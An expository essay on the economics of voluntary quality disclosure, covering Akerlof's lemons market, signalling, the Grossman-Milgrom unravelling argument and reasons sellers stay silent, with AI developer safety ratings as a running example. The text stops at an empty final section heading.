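# Voluntary disclosure of quality: when it unravels, and when opacity prevents it

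## Hidden quality and the ways a seller can reveal it

Voluntary disclosure of quality means that a seller gives buyers proof of how good its product is, although no law requires it to. A hospital may report that most of its doctors are board certified, and a carmaker may publish performance figures. Suppose an outside body offers to rate artificial intelligence (AI) developers on safety, and no developer has to take part. The safe developers would like a good rating to show their customers. This may force the others to get rated too, because customers may assume that an unrated developer is unsafe. If that happens, a regulator has little to do, but otherwise the ratings will cover the firms that least need watching.

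Since about 1981, economists have answered yes, given certain assumptions. Most of the difficulty lies in those assumptions, which are easiest to see in the opposite case, a market where sellers can prove nothing.

### The market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) asked what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). After owning a car for some time, the seller has a fair idea whether it is a lemon. Buyers can't tell, so good cars and lemons have to sell at the same price.

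The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared, simplifies the model to two qualities. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of the used cars are good and half are lemons. A good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner; a lemon is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. Every car should be sold, since each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But a buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000, and at that price the owner of a good car keeps it. Buyers therefore expect only lemons to be for sale, and the price drops to $4,000 or less. The good cars go unsold, although many buyers would have paid $9,000 for one if they could be sure of its quality.

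Hidden quality does not always do this. With the same values, the owners of good cars stay in the market as long as lemons make up less than a third of the total, because the average is then above $8,000. In general, good sellers leave when

v_H > λw_L + (1 − λ)w_H

where λ is the share of low-quality units, w_L and w_H are what a low-quality and a high-quality unit are worth to a buyer, and v_H is what a high-quality unit is worth to its owner.

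In Akerlof's own version, quality varies continuously and no cars sell at all. Quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth x to its owner and 3x/2 to a buyer. At a price p of up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell, so the average car on offer has quality p/2 and is worth 3p/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price. Above a price of 2, every car is for sale, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. Akerlof put the loss at half a unit of value per car. He also argued that dishonesty does harm by driving honest sellers out of business, as well as by cheating buyers.

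In game theory, a seller's *type* is its true quality, which the seller knows but the buyer doesn't. The example with two kinds of car has two types. When the two types look the same to buyers and sell for the same price, they are *pooling*.

*Bayesian updating* is the rule a buyer should use to learn from what he sees. He weights the share of each type by how likely that type was to produce what he observed. Suppose a mechanic's inspection passes 90 per cent of good cars and 30 per cent of lemons. Out of 100 cars, half of them lemons, 45 good cars and 15 lemons pass, so a car with a pass is good with probability 45/60, or three in four, and is worth $8,500 to a buyer. That is enough to bring back most owners of good cars, even though the inspection is rather poor. The same rule applies when a seller shows no report. If every lemon owner and one in five owners of good cars show no report,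 50 lemons and 10 good cars come without one, and a buyer should value such a car at $5,000. Marking down a silent seller in this way is called the *sceptical inference*.

An *equilibrium* is a state in which each side does the best it can given what the other does, and buyers' beliefs match what sellers do. In the first example, a price of $7,000 is not an equilibrium, because buyers expect an average car and don't get one. At $4,000, only lemons are on sale and buyers expect lemons, so that price is an equilibrium. Nobody has a reason to change what they do, though most people may wish things were different.

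### What the buyer can find out, and when

Used cars are a mild case of hidden quality in one respect, because the buyer learns how good the car is after a few months of driving. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, distinguished between search and experience qualities, as he had four years earlier. A buyer can check search qualities before paying, such as the style of a dress, but can learn experience qualities only through use, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna. With experience qualities, the buyer's main power is to refuse to buy again, which constrains sellers who depend on repeat customers.

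Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which are expensive to judge even after the purchase. In car repair, the standard example, the engine runs again, but the motorist does not know whether it needed the new part or whether the mechanic fitted one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, also list taxi rides in a strange city and medical treatment. They mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to undergo one of seven major operations. They define a credence good somewhat differently, as one where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. The older sense, a quality that use does not reveal, matters more for safety.

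The safety of an AI system probably doesn't all belong in one class. A user who looks up a reference that a chatbot invented learns something by experience, but experience teaches a single user almost nothing about rare, serious failures. Suppose one system causes serious harm once in 100,000 conversations and another once in 10,000. After 1,000 conversations, a user has a 99 per cent chance of having seen no harm from the safer system and a 90 per cent chance of having seen none from the other. If he began by thinking he was equally likely to have either system, a clean record should make him only about 52 per cent confident that he has the safer one. Someone who could pool the records of a million such users would know immediately which system it was.

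Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) draw roughly this distinction in *AI Certification*. They count safety against rare or diverse threats as a credence attribute, because a pattern emerges only over many observations and an organised third party can collect them. They add a harder class, Potemkin attributes, which no outsider can identify without inside information. Their example is whether a developer tested its system rigorously before release. They put security in both classes, which seems fair, since outsiders can attack a system and count their successes but cannot see how the developer guards it.

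Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compare the user of a complex machine-learning model to an airline passenger, who cannot evaluate the aviation software. People who cannot tell how risky a system is cannot adjust what they pay for it, so the developer gains less from making it safe. Askell and colleagues also raise a problem that the lemons model leaves out, which is that a product can harm people who did not buy it. A car with bad brakes, for example, endangers pedestrians as well as its driver. To the extent that an AI system harms people who never bought it, better information will not solve the problem, because even a perfectly informed buyer may not pay to prevent that harm.

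Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a lemons market of AI systems in the laboratory. Participants did tasks such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews, and in each round could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them lemons. With no information about the systems, people still used them, unlike Akerlof's buyers, who leave the market, but they used AI too little when lemons were few and too much when lemons were common. When the experimenters displayed each system's accuracy but withheld a second score, for the quality of its data, participants avoided many of the lemons, and the gain was large enough to offset a doubling in their number. Even with full information, participants handed over only about 58 per cent of decisions to systems that were right nine times in ten. The experiment tested how people respond to disclosed quality, but no seller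 in it chose whether to disclose, so the results don't show which sellers would have done so.

### Talk, signals, proof and certificates

The seller of a good car can say that it is good, but so can the seller of a lemon. Economists call a costless statement that nobody can check *cheap talk*. Nelson's example is a stomach remedy advertised as the most soothing on the market, a claim its maker would have reason to make even if the remedy were the least soothing. Cheap talk can still inform buyers when they and the seller want the same thing. Buyers can trust the claim that the remedy is for upset stomachs, because the maker gains little by selling it to people with athlete's foot. A developer's announcement that it puts safety first is more like the "most soothing" claim, even if the developer is sincere.

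Michael Spence, who shared the prize with Akerlof, used the example of education to show how an action can reveal quality when words cannot. Suppose employers will pay a worker $20,000 more in total if they believe the worker is highly productive, and suppose education doesn't make anyone more productive. A year of study costs a productive worker $5,000 in effort and money and an unproductive one $10,000. If employers treat a three-year degree as the mark of productivity, the productive worker enrols, paying $15,000 to gain $20,000. The unproductive worker would have to pay $30,000 for the same gain, so doesn't enrol. The employers' belief is therefore correct, and the result is a *separating* equilibrium. If a year cost both workers the same, employers could not use degrees to tell them apart. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences states the condition that signalling succeeds only if its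 cost differs enough between the types. Even when this condition holds, signalling may not occur, because there is another equilibrium in which employers ignore degrees and pay everyone the average, so no one studies.

A warranty relies on the same difference in cost, because a promise of repairs is more expensive to keep when the product is a lemon. It also compensates the buyer when the product fails. But it works only if the buyer can notice the failure and trace it to the product. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, observe that cars and televisions carry warranties while hospital care almost never does, since patients struggle to judge the service even afterwards. In Nelson's account, brands and heavy advertising also depend on customers who learn the quality and buy again. All of these signals are weaker for credence qualities. A warranty against a rare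 disaster is also limited because the damage may exceed what the seller can pay.

*Verifiable disclosure*, or hard evidence, is a statement that the seller may withhold but cannot falsify, such as a service record or an audited account. It convinces the buyer because the owner of a lemon has no good record to show, even if the record cost the good owner nothing. Jiang, in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, sorts models of disclosure by what the informed party is free to say. Under verifiable disclosure it can tell the truth or stay silent, under costly misreporting it can lie at a cost, and under cheap talk it can say anything for free. Only under verifiable disclosure is silence the one way for a seller to hide bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom used this to derive the unravelling result, in which all but the worst sellers disclose.

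Much of what sellers know about their own goods is not hard evidence, but certification can turn it into hard evidence. In Cihon and colleagues' terms, an applicant submits an object, an assessor examines it against stated criteria, and a certifier attests the outcome to an audience. The object may be a product, a person, an organisation or a process, so certificates can cover Potemkin attributes, which no test of the finished product would reveal. The assessor and the certifier are often the same body. Sometimes the applicant is also its own certifier, and then the certificate is close to cheap talk unless audits or liability stand behind it. A certificate is also only as reliable as its test, and the mechanic's inspection, for example, let through 30 per cent of the lemons. Even when a certifier applies its criteria faithfully, meeting them may do little for the safety that people cared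 about.

### Opt-in, unsolicited and mandatory ratings

Certifiers differ in whether they need the consent of the firm they rate. An *opt-in rating* exists, or becomes public, only if the firm agrees. The forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories worked this way from 1894, when it began to test electrical devices for a fee. Dranove and Jin remark that this let makers of good devices set themselves apart. The Leapfrog Group's hospital ratings also depend on consent, because the group must get its data from the hospitals.

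An *unsolicited rating* is a score that an outsider publishes whether or not the firm cooperates. U.S. News & World Report can rank colleges from public information, and some outside groups score AI developers the same way. The rater sees only what is already public or what firms choose to provide. An unsolicited rating can therefore depend partly on voluntary disclosure, as when the rater sends out a questionnaire and some firms leave it blank.

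A *mandatory rating* is one that the law requires. American carmakers must measure fuel economy and report it to the Environmental Protection Agency, and local health boards inspect restaurant kitchens. Such rules tend to cover only some aspects of quality. Dranove and Jin note that American food manufacturers must report nutritional content, but the regulator does not evaluate taste.

What a missing rating means depends on how firms come to be rated. If the law requires a rating, its absence suggests that the firm is exempt or breaking the law. If the rater acts without being asked, it may simply never have looked at the firm. If ratings are opt-in, the firm either chose not to be rated or saw its result and withheld it, and customers who know the rating was available can ask why. The hope that safe developers will get others to follow them depends on opt-in ratings and on customers asking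 why a firm has none.

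## The unravelling argument, step by step

When buyers know that a seller could prove its quality, they can infer something about that quality from its silence. *Unravelling* is the reasoning that follows. The best silent seller gets the price of an average silent seller, so it gains by disclosing. The remaining silent sellers are worse on average, and the best of them gains by disclosing too. This continues until only the worst seller is silent, and buyers can tell its quality from its silence.

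### Where the argument came from

In Akerlof's market, the owner of a good car keeps it because buyers offer only an average price. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, considered certification as an alternative to leaving the market. His examples came from the labour market, where an employer who can't tell workers apart pays them all the same. He found that certification "unravels from the top down". As in Akerlof's market, the best sellers leave the pool first and the average quality of the rest falls, but Viscusi's sellers leave the pool by certifying, so they stay in the market and get a price that reflects their quality.

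Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, studied bids for a company's shares when the law makes the bidder state its purpose. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, generalised their result to the sale of any product. He thought the result was fairly obvious when many sellers compete, because a good seller can always set itself apart from the bad ones and charge more. So he studied a single seller with a new product, whose customers have never dealt with it before and never will again. Such a seller has the most to gain from misleading its customers, but Grossman found that it cannot do so if they reason correctly about why it discloses what it does.

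In the same year, Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, presented the argument as what he called a persuasion game. An interested party tries to influence someone else's decision by choosing which verifiable information to show. The two could be a salesman and a customer, a regulated firm and its regulator, or the two sides in a court case. Milgrom's salesman has several pieces of data about the product, and the customer decides how much to buy. Milgrom noted that his proof was essentially the one in Grossman's 1980 working paper.

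*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when a decision-maker, such as a judge, needs rival parties to bring out the truth. A single interested party may be enough if the decision-maker thinks strategically and knows which facts matter and what the party wants. Otherwise, adding rivals is not generally enough, although it can help when their interests are sufficiently opposed. A buyer who understands the seller's motives can therefore get by without competition between sellers.

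### The game

The seller knows its own quality. Buyers know only which qualities exist, how common each one is, and that the seller knows its own. The seller can either prove its exact quality at no cost or stay silent.

The argument assumes that sellers cannot lie. Grossman justifies this by supposing that they guarantee what they say. A jeweller who writes down a diamond's weight will take the diamond back if it weighs less, and buyers ignore any statement he doesn't guarantee. Milgrom mentions product demonstrations and truth-in-advertising laws.

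The seller wants the highest price it can get, and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth, given what they have seen. In the lecture notes *Information Disclosure*, Georgiadis arrives at that price by having two buyers bid against each other. Grossman arrives at it with a monopolist who charges each customer all that the product is worth to him. The result therefore doesn't depend on which side has the bargaining power. The two sides deal only once, so the seller has no reputation to protect. The seller also has no use for the product and will sell at any price, which leaves aside owners who withdraw their goods.

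### Five qualities

Suppose quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and a product's value to a buyer equals its quality. If nobody discloses, buyers learn nothing from silence and pay the average, 3. Sellers of quality 4 and 5 can get a higher price by proving their quality. Once buyers expect this, they know that a silent seller has quality 1, 2 or 3, so they pay that seller only 2.

| Round | Qualities still silent | What silence is worth | Who gains by disclosing |
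|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | nobody |

The seller of quality 3 has no reason to disclose in the first round, because it earns the same either way. It discloses in the second round because better sellers have left the silent group. The seller of quality 2 ends up worse off, getting 2 instead of the 3 it got at the start. It would have preferred that no seller could prove its quality, but once the better sellers have disclosed, it does better by disclosing too than by letting buyers think it might be the worst.

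Sellers as a group gain nothing, because the average price is 3 both before and after disclosure. The sellers of quality 4 and 5 gain three units in total, and the sellers of quality 1 and 2 lose three. Disclosure adds value when it allows a sale that would not otherwise happen, as it would for Akerlof's good cars.

Changing the proportions changes only the number of rounds and what each seller gains. Suppose 96 sellers in 100 have quality 5 and there is one seller of each other quality. Silence is worth 4.9 at first, so the best sellers gain only 0.1 by disclosing. They still disclose, which lowers the value of silence to 2.5, and the rest follow.

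The rounds make the logic easier to follow, but they don't have to take place. To find the equilibrium directly, let s be the price buyers pay a silent seller. Sellers with quality above s disclose, and those below s stay silent. If s were more than 1, the seller of quality 1 would be silent, and no silent seller would be worth more than s. The average silent seller would then be worth less than s, and buyers would be overpaying. So s must be 1.

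Milgrom's proof covers any number of qualities and any kind of data. Let θ be quality, x the data that the seller has, and r(x) the report that it chooses to make. The seller could always have revealed x exactly, so in equilibrium its report must leave buyers with at least as good an opinion of the product:

E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)]

The left side is the quality a buyer would expect after seeing all the data, and the right side is what he expects after seeing only the report. Averaged over all the data a seller might have, both sides equal E[θ], the average quality, because buyers who reason correctly are right on average. If some sellers did strictly better by being vague, the right side would have the higher average, which is impossible. The two sides must therefore be equal, and no report leaves out anything that matters to the buyer. In the five-quality example, every seller gets at least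 what its product is worth and the average price is 3, so none can get more.

Grossman's proof starts with two sellers, one with a good product and one with a bad one, who make the same disclosure. A buyer who pays a price that is fair for the two products on average gets a bargain if the product is the good one. The seller of the good product could therefore charge more by revealing its quality.

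### A continuous scale

The same argument works when quality can take any value in a range, and the formulas become simpler. Suppose quality q is uniform on [0, 1], so every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and buyers pay expected quality. Every silent seller gets the same price, so only sellers whose quality is above that price want to disclose. This gives a *disclosure threshold*, t, above which sellers disclose and below which they stay silent.

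The silent sellers are then spread evenly between 0 and t, so silence is worth t/2. A seller exactly at the threshold gets t if it discloses and t/2 if it doesn't. Its gain from disclosing is

t − t/2 = t/2

which is positive whenever t is above 0. Every silent seller with quality between t/2 and t also gains by disclosing, so t cannot have been the threshold. The only equilibrium is t = 0, where everyone discloses except perhaps the very worst seller.

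Jiang works through the rounds for this case, with a manager who wants to sell a firm. Silence is worth 1/2 at first, then 1/4, then 1/8, and the share of firms that are still silent halves each time. After ten rounds it is less than one in a thousand. Jiang also gives a version for other distributions, in which the threshold must satisfy

t = E[q | q ≤ t]

A seller at the threshold t must be exactly as good as the average of the sellers at or below it. When quality is spread over a continuous range that starts at 0, this is true only at t = 0.

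The gain t/2 shrinks as the threshold falls. The seller at the threshold gains 0.25 by disclosing when half of the sellers are silent, but only 0.01 when 2 per cent are. A small obstacle would therefore be enough to stop the process before the threshold reaches zero.

### Why buyers are sceptical

Buyers' suspicion follows from the equilibrium and does not have to be assumed. Suppose that buyers in the five-quality example were more trusting and paid a silent seller 2. The seller of quality 1 would stay silent, the sellers of quality 3, 4 and 5 would disclose, and the seller of quality 2 would be indifferent. Even if the seller of quality 2 always stayed silent, buyers would be paying 2 for products worth 1.5 on average, so their trust would be inconsistent with what sellers do.

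If every seller discloses, including the worst, buyers never meet a silent seller, so Bayesian updating doesn't determine what they should believe about one. But the worst seller, whose quality is 1, will disclose only if silence would earn it no more than 1. Buyers must therefore still expect the lowest quality from a silent seller.

The argument assumes that buyers respond sensibly to proof. Milgrom describes an equilibrium in which the customer has resolved to ignore the salesman's reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful, and neither can gain by changing his behaviour alone. Milgrom thought it unreasonable that a customer would ignore precise information, so he used a stricter standard, *sequential equilibrium*, which requires the customer to act in his own interest on any report he might receive, even an unexpected one. A customer who saw proof of high quality would then buy more,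 so a salesman with a good product would show the proof.

The equilibrium in which employers ignore degrees in Spence's model is harder to dismiss than one in which buyers ignore proof of quality. What employers can infer from a degree depends entirely on which workers choose to get one, so ignoring it may be reasonable. But proof that a product has quality 5 means the same thing whichever other sellers disclose, so a buyer has no good reason to ignore it.

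Grossman stresses that buyers also need not have learned from experience which disclosures go with which qualities. They can work it out from the seller's motives, by asking which seller would profit from saying nothing. The result can therefore apply to a new product from a firm that nobody has dealt with before, but it depends heavily on people's ability to reason this way.

### Claims of "at least"

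Sellers often disclose a range rather than an exact figure. They may say that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, or that a fund has returned "over 5 per cent". Such statements can be true but omit a lot. Grossman and Milgrom both allow for this by letting the seller name any set of qualities that includes the true one. Silence is then equivalent to naming the full range of qualities, which is the vaguest statement a seller can make.

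Grossman's example is a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller knows the exact number. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. By the same reasoning, if a seller reveals only that its quality is 3, 6 or 7, the quality must be 3, because a seller with 6 or 7 would have proved the higher figure.

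In the five-quality example, then, buyers read "at least 3" as 3. They value every range at its lowest point, so a seller gains nothing by being vague and full disclosure still results. For this, it is enough that each seller can make a true statement that no worse seller could truthfully make. A seller of quality 3 can do so by saying "at least 3", even if it can't prove its exact quality. An upper limit adds nothing, because no seller wants to look worse than it is.

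The inference is less harsh when buyers have limited attention. Milgrom considers a customer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. Suppose there are ten test results and the customer has time for three. In Milgrom's equilibrium, the salesman shows the best three, say 90, 88 and 85, and the customer assumes each of the other seven is 85 or lower. The customer doesn't learn every result, but he doesn't think the three are typical either. If the salesman showed only two when the customer had time for three, the customer would assume the worst about the other eight.

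### Warranties in place of proof

Sellers sometimes know a product's quality but find it too expensive to prove. For example, it is much easier to verify that a car has broken down than to verify how well the factory built it. Grossman shows that a warranty against breakdown can then replace proof, and that buyers should be suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty.

Suppose a car is worth $10,000 to a buyer if it runs and $4,000 if it breaks down. A full warranty pays $6,000 for a breakdown. The buyer ends up with $10,000 of value either way, so he will pay up to $10,000 without knowing how reliable the car is. At that price, a seller whose cars break down 10 per cent of the time pays out $600 per car on average and keeps $9,400. A seller whose cars break down half of the time keeps $7,000. Each seller earns what its cars are worth on average, as it would if buyers knew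 their quality.

Suppose a seller offers a car for $9,000 with no warranty. A seller would prefer this only if it would keep less than $9,000 under a full warranty, which means its cars break down more than one time in six. Such a car is worth less than $9,000 on average, so the buyer should refuse it.

In signalling models such as Spence's, better sellers offer larger warranties, and buyers learn the quality from the size of the warranty. In Grossman's model all sellers offer the same full warranty, so buyers never learn the quality and have no need to. This result requires that buyers can't influence whether the product fails. Grossman was surprised that full warranties were not more common, and remarked that he could buy insurance against theft but not from the firm that sold him a burglar alarm.

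### Weaker assumptions

Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990) later extended the result from a single informed party to several players who each hold private information and may disclose it before they compete. Rival firms, for example, might disclose their costs before deciding how much to produce. The paper gives conditions under which every player reveals everything.

Seidmann and Winter (1997) dropped the assumption that every type of seller wants the same thing from the buyer. For example, an honest adviser with a slight bias may want a client to spend a little more than the client should, so the adviser's preferred spending depends on the client's true needs. Wu (2022) explains in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* that full disclosure can survive this change but requires stronger conditions. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014) sought conditions for a weaker result,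 that at least one equilibrium has full disclosure, even if others do not.

Full disclosure could fail in these settings. Suppose a profitable firm wants to look unprofitable to avoid a tax, and an unprofitable firm wants to look profitable to get a loan. If people took silence as a sign of low profits, the profitable firm would stay silent. If they took it as a sign of high profits, the unprofitable firm would stay silent. So there is no interpretation of silence that would lead both firms to disclose.

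Wu's own result is that full disclosure is the only outcome if the seller can prove any true statement, the seller always wants the buyer to do more of the same thing, such as buying more units, and each further step benefits the buyer less than the one before. These conditions are weaker than Milgrom's assumptions about the buyer, so unravelling does not depend on the exact form of his model.

Grossman concluded that a law requiring disclosure is unnecessary where disclosure costs nothing and sellers cannot lie. He warned that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and urged "extreme caution" about the policy conclusion. For a seller whose quality is measured on a single scale, the argument depends on five premises.

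1. The seller knows its quality. Buyers must also be sure that it does, since a silent seller might otherwise have nothing to report. Milgrom acknowledges that his model takes this to an extreme, because in effect the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

2. The seller can prove its quality, and the proof is fine enough to separate it from worse sellers. A certificate that showed only whether quality was 3 or more would leave sellers of quality 3, 4 and 5 pooling at a price of 4. In one of Wu's examples, a degree proves that a job applicant is skilled, but not whether the skill is in finance or accounting. Accountants prefer the finance job, so some of them present the degree and claim to be financial analysts, and the employer can't fully tell the two apart.

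3. Proof costs a negligible amount. Grossman counts the cost of explaining the evidence as well as the cost of checking it. A doctor who wanted a patient to understand his contribution to the study of ulcers might have to teach him four years of medicine. He could say instead that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is quick to say but hard to verify.

4. The seller always prefers buyers to think its quality is higher. If a good seller had some reason to look mediocre, its silence would no longer be a sign of low quality.

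5. Buyers know all of this and draw the inference. They must notice that the proof is missing, understand that the seller could have supplied it, and mark the seller down accordingly, which people in laboratory experiments often fail to do. They must also know what to ask about. Grossman gives the example of a house, which can have so many possible defects that a buyer may have no idea which ones to raise.

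## Sellers who could prove good quality but gain by staying silent

A seller that can prove its product is good may still do better by staying silent, either because the proof costs more than it brings in or because the seller loses something when buyers learn how good the product is. Buyers then cannot conclude that a silent seller is the worst in the market. Depending on the seller's reason for staying silent, its product may be poor, middling or the best available.

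### When proof costs money

Take the continuous scale again, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, and suppose that disclosure costs c for each unit sold, measured in the same units as the price. A seller at the threshold t keeps t − c if it discloses. If it stays silent it gets t/2, the average quality of the silent sellers. At the threshold the two are equal:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If c is 0.05, the threshold is 0.1, so 10% of sellers stay silent and sell for 0.05. If c is 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.4, so 40% stay silent and sell for 0.2. A seller of quality 0.39 then gets about half of what its product is worth, because proving its quality would leave it with 0.19. Once c reaches 0.5, no seller gains by disclosing, because even the best seller would keep at most 0.5, the price it would get if everyone stayed silent.

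The premise that proof costs a negligible amount fails here, so the worst sellers stay silent, and middling ones do too if the cost is high. Buyers are still sceptical of silent sellers, but less so. When the cost c is 0.2, they can infer from silence only that quality is below 0.4, and they can't tell a seller of quality 0.39 from one of quality 0.01.

The idea comes from *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) and from Verrecchia (1983), who applied it to managers with private news about their firms. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) explains that Verrecchia showed that the threshold rises with the cost, and later showed that it falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts a firm more. If the cost is a fixed fee, c is the fee divided by the number of units sold, so it is smaller for a firm with many customers.

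A small cost of proof can prevent much more disclosure when most sellers are good. In the earlier example where 96 sellers in 100 have quality 5, the best sellers gain only 0.1 by being the first to disclose. If proof costs 0.2, everyone stays silent. The same cost also allows a second equilibrium, because whether good sellers disclose depends on what buyers expect. If buyers expect good sellers to disclose, a silent seller gets only 1, so every seller except the worst pays for proof.

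At c = 0.2, three-fifths of sellers pay to disclose, which costs 0.12 per seller across the whole market, or almost a quarter of the average product's value. In this simple model, the spending only moves income from worse sellers to better ones. Jovanovic concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is best for society, and that a government should, if anything, subsidise sales without disclosure. He warned that his results seemed to depend on special features of the model, particularly the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent their quality. The model also treats quality as fixed, and the spending might be worthwhile if disclosure led sellers to make better products.

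Even a trivial cost will keep a seller from disclosing if it has nothing to gain. Dranove and Jin point to good sellers, often non-profits, that are already full or whose prices are regulated. Some teaching hospitals have been reluctant to embrace report cards for this reason, so in these cases the highest-quality sellers stay silent. A seller with a good score this year may also stay silent for fear that buyers will expect to see next year's score, which could be lower.

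### Evidence that helps rivals

Evidence that persuades buyers may also reach competitors. To prove that its battery will last ten years, a manufacturer may have to explain the chemistry, which competitors can then copy. The profit a firm loses this way is called a *proprietary cost*.

A certifier charges good and bad sellers much the same fee, but a proprietary cost may be highest for the best seller, which has the most worth copying. In the five-quality example, suppose the seller of quality 5 uses a secret process, and proving its quality would reveal the process and cost it 4.5. It would keep only 0.5 by disclosing, so it stays silent. The sellers of quality 1 and 2 also stay silent, and buyers pay each silent seller the average quality of the three, about 2.67. The sellers of quality 3 and 4 disclose. The best product therefore sells at the same price as the two worst, and a buyer who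 avoids silent sellers will miss it.

How much a rival can do with the information depends on how the firms compete. Darrough (1993) studied two firms with private information about either demand or their own costs. Firms that compete on quantity would not commit to sharing what they know about demand, because a rival that learned demand was strong would produce more. Firms that compete on price would not commit to sharing their costs, because a rival that learned these were low would cut its own price. Darrough found that enforced disclosure of demand information might make both quantity-competing firms and their customers better off, so a firm's reluctance to disclose doesn't prove that disclosure would harm the industry.

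A certifier can reduce proprietary costs by examining the evidence in private and publishing only the result. This helps only if the firm trusts the certifier with its secrets and buyers trust the result without seeing the evidence.

### Price competition

Competition can weaken a firm's incentive to disclose quality even when rivals learn nothing they could copy. *Quality Disclosure and Competition* (Levin, Peck and Ye, 2009) finds that when disclosure is costly, two competing firms disclose less than they would as a cartel. *Voluntary Quality Disclosure and Market Interaction* (Guo and Zhao, 2009) likewise finds that competing firms reveal less than a monopolist. One reason is that a competing firm has to pass some of the value its disclosure creates on to customers through lower prices. Levin, Peck and Ye also find that firms still disclose more than is best for consumers and firms combined,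 but less than is best for consumers alone.

Disclosure can also reduce prices directly, by showing buyers that two products are nearly the same. Suppose firm A has proved that its quality is 1. Buyers differ in how much they care about quality, so the most they would pay for A's product is spread evenly between $0 and $100, and each would pay half as much for a product of quality 0.5. Neither firm has production costs. If buyers think firm B's quality is 0.5, the firms settle on prices of about $29 for A and $7 for B, and B earns $204 from every 100 potential buyers. If buyers think it is 0.9, the prices drop to about $6 and $3, and B earns only $94. B earns the most when buyers think its quality is about 0.57, which is high enough to attract customers but far enough below A's to limit price competition.

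Now suppose B's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, B discloses only if its quality is between about 0.49 and 0.65. When B is silent, buyers reasonably expect a quality of about 0.49 on average, which suits B whether its quality is below that range or above it. In another equilibrium, buyers assume that a silent B is worthless, so B has to disclose.

Board (2009), in *Competition and Disclosure*, showed that competition of this kind can prevent full disclosure even when disclosure is free. In the model, the better firm always discloses, but its rival may prefer to have buyers assume its product is average. A law that forced both to disclose could increase competition and help consumers at the firms' expense. The unravelling argument assumes that a seller always wants buyers to think more highly of its product, and that assumption fails here.

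In *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006), products differ in location as well as quality. For example, two restaurants stand at opposite ends of a town, and people who care a lot about hygiene tend to live near restaurant B. Crossing the town costs a diner $10, and those who care about hygiene would pay $4 more for a kitchen they know is excellent than for one they think is average. If both restaurants prove that their kitchens are excellent, each charges $10 and gets half the diners, so it earns $5 per resident of the town. If only B discloses, and diners assume that A is average, A charges about $11.80 and B about $13.20. A's silence thus raises its own earnings to $5.60 per resident and B's to $6.93.

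Both restaurants earn more because each now serves the diners at its own end of town. The fussier diners choose B, the rest choose A, and fewer would switch for a small discount. If A proved it was as clean as B, it would compete for B's customers, and B would respond by cutting its prices. So once B has proved its quality, A stays silent whether its kitchen is excellent or poor, and diners are right to assume it is average. If B's kitchen were known to be poor, an excellent A would disclose its quality.

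Hotz and Xiao acknowledge that this equilibrium is not the only one. If diners assumed that a silent restaurant was dirty, A would have to disclose. The result also requires tastes to be closely tied to location. If people who care about hygiene are spread evenly across the town, full disclosure returns.

What buyers learn also depends on whether firms can reveal each other's quality. In the restaurant example, B benefits when diners think an excellent A is average, so it would not correct them. But if A's kitchen were poor and B could prove it, B would do so and win most of A's customers. Diners could therefore infer from B's silence about A that A was excellent. Dearden, Goldbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Competitive Disclosure of Multiple Product Attributes*, studied two firms whose products each have two qualities, such as the performance and comfort of a car. Either firm's disclosure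 reveals the qualities of both products, as when a carmaker publicises a magazine's comparison. Buyers learn all the qualities if disclosure is free, but some stay hidden if it costs anything.

Firms may also stay silent because buyers can already infer quality from prices. Janssen and Roy (2011), in *Strategic Disclosure and Signaling of Product Quality with Price Competition*, consider two firms that each have either a good or a bad product and do not know which the other has. Buyers take a low price as a sign of a bad product, so a good firm that undercut its rival would look bad. This keeps prices high, and both firms may prefer silence to disclosure as a result. Suppose a good product costs $6 more to make than a bad one, but buyers value it at only $4 more. A firm that proved its product was good would lose every customer to a rival known to be bad, since the rival could offer better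 value. Neither firm discloses in this case, however little it costs to do so. Buyers may still work out which product is good, but they pay more than they would if the firms had disclosed.

Trade associations have opposed mandatory disclosure, which would be odd if their members were about to disclose anyway. Hotz and Xiao mention that the American restaurant association objected in 1998 to the public display of hygiene grades in Los Angeles County. Associations may oppose disclosure because silence keeps prices high, but they may instead be protecting their worst members.

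### Good sellers who don't boast

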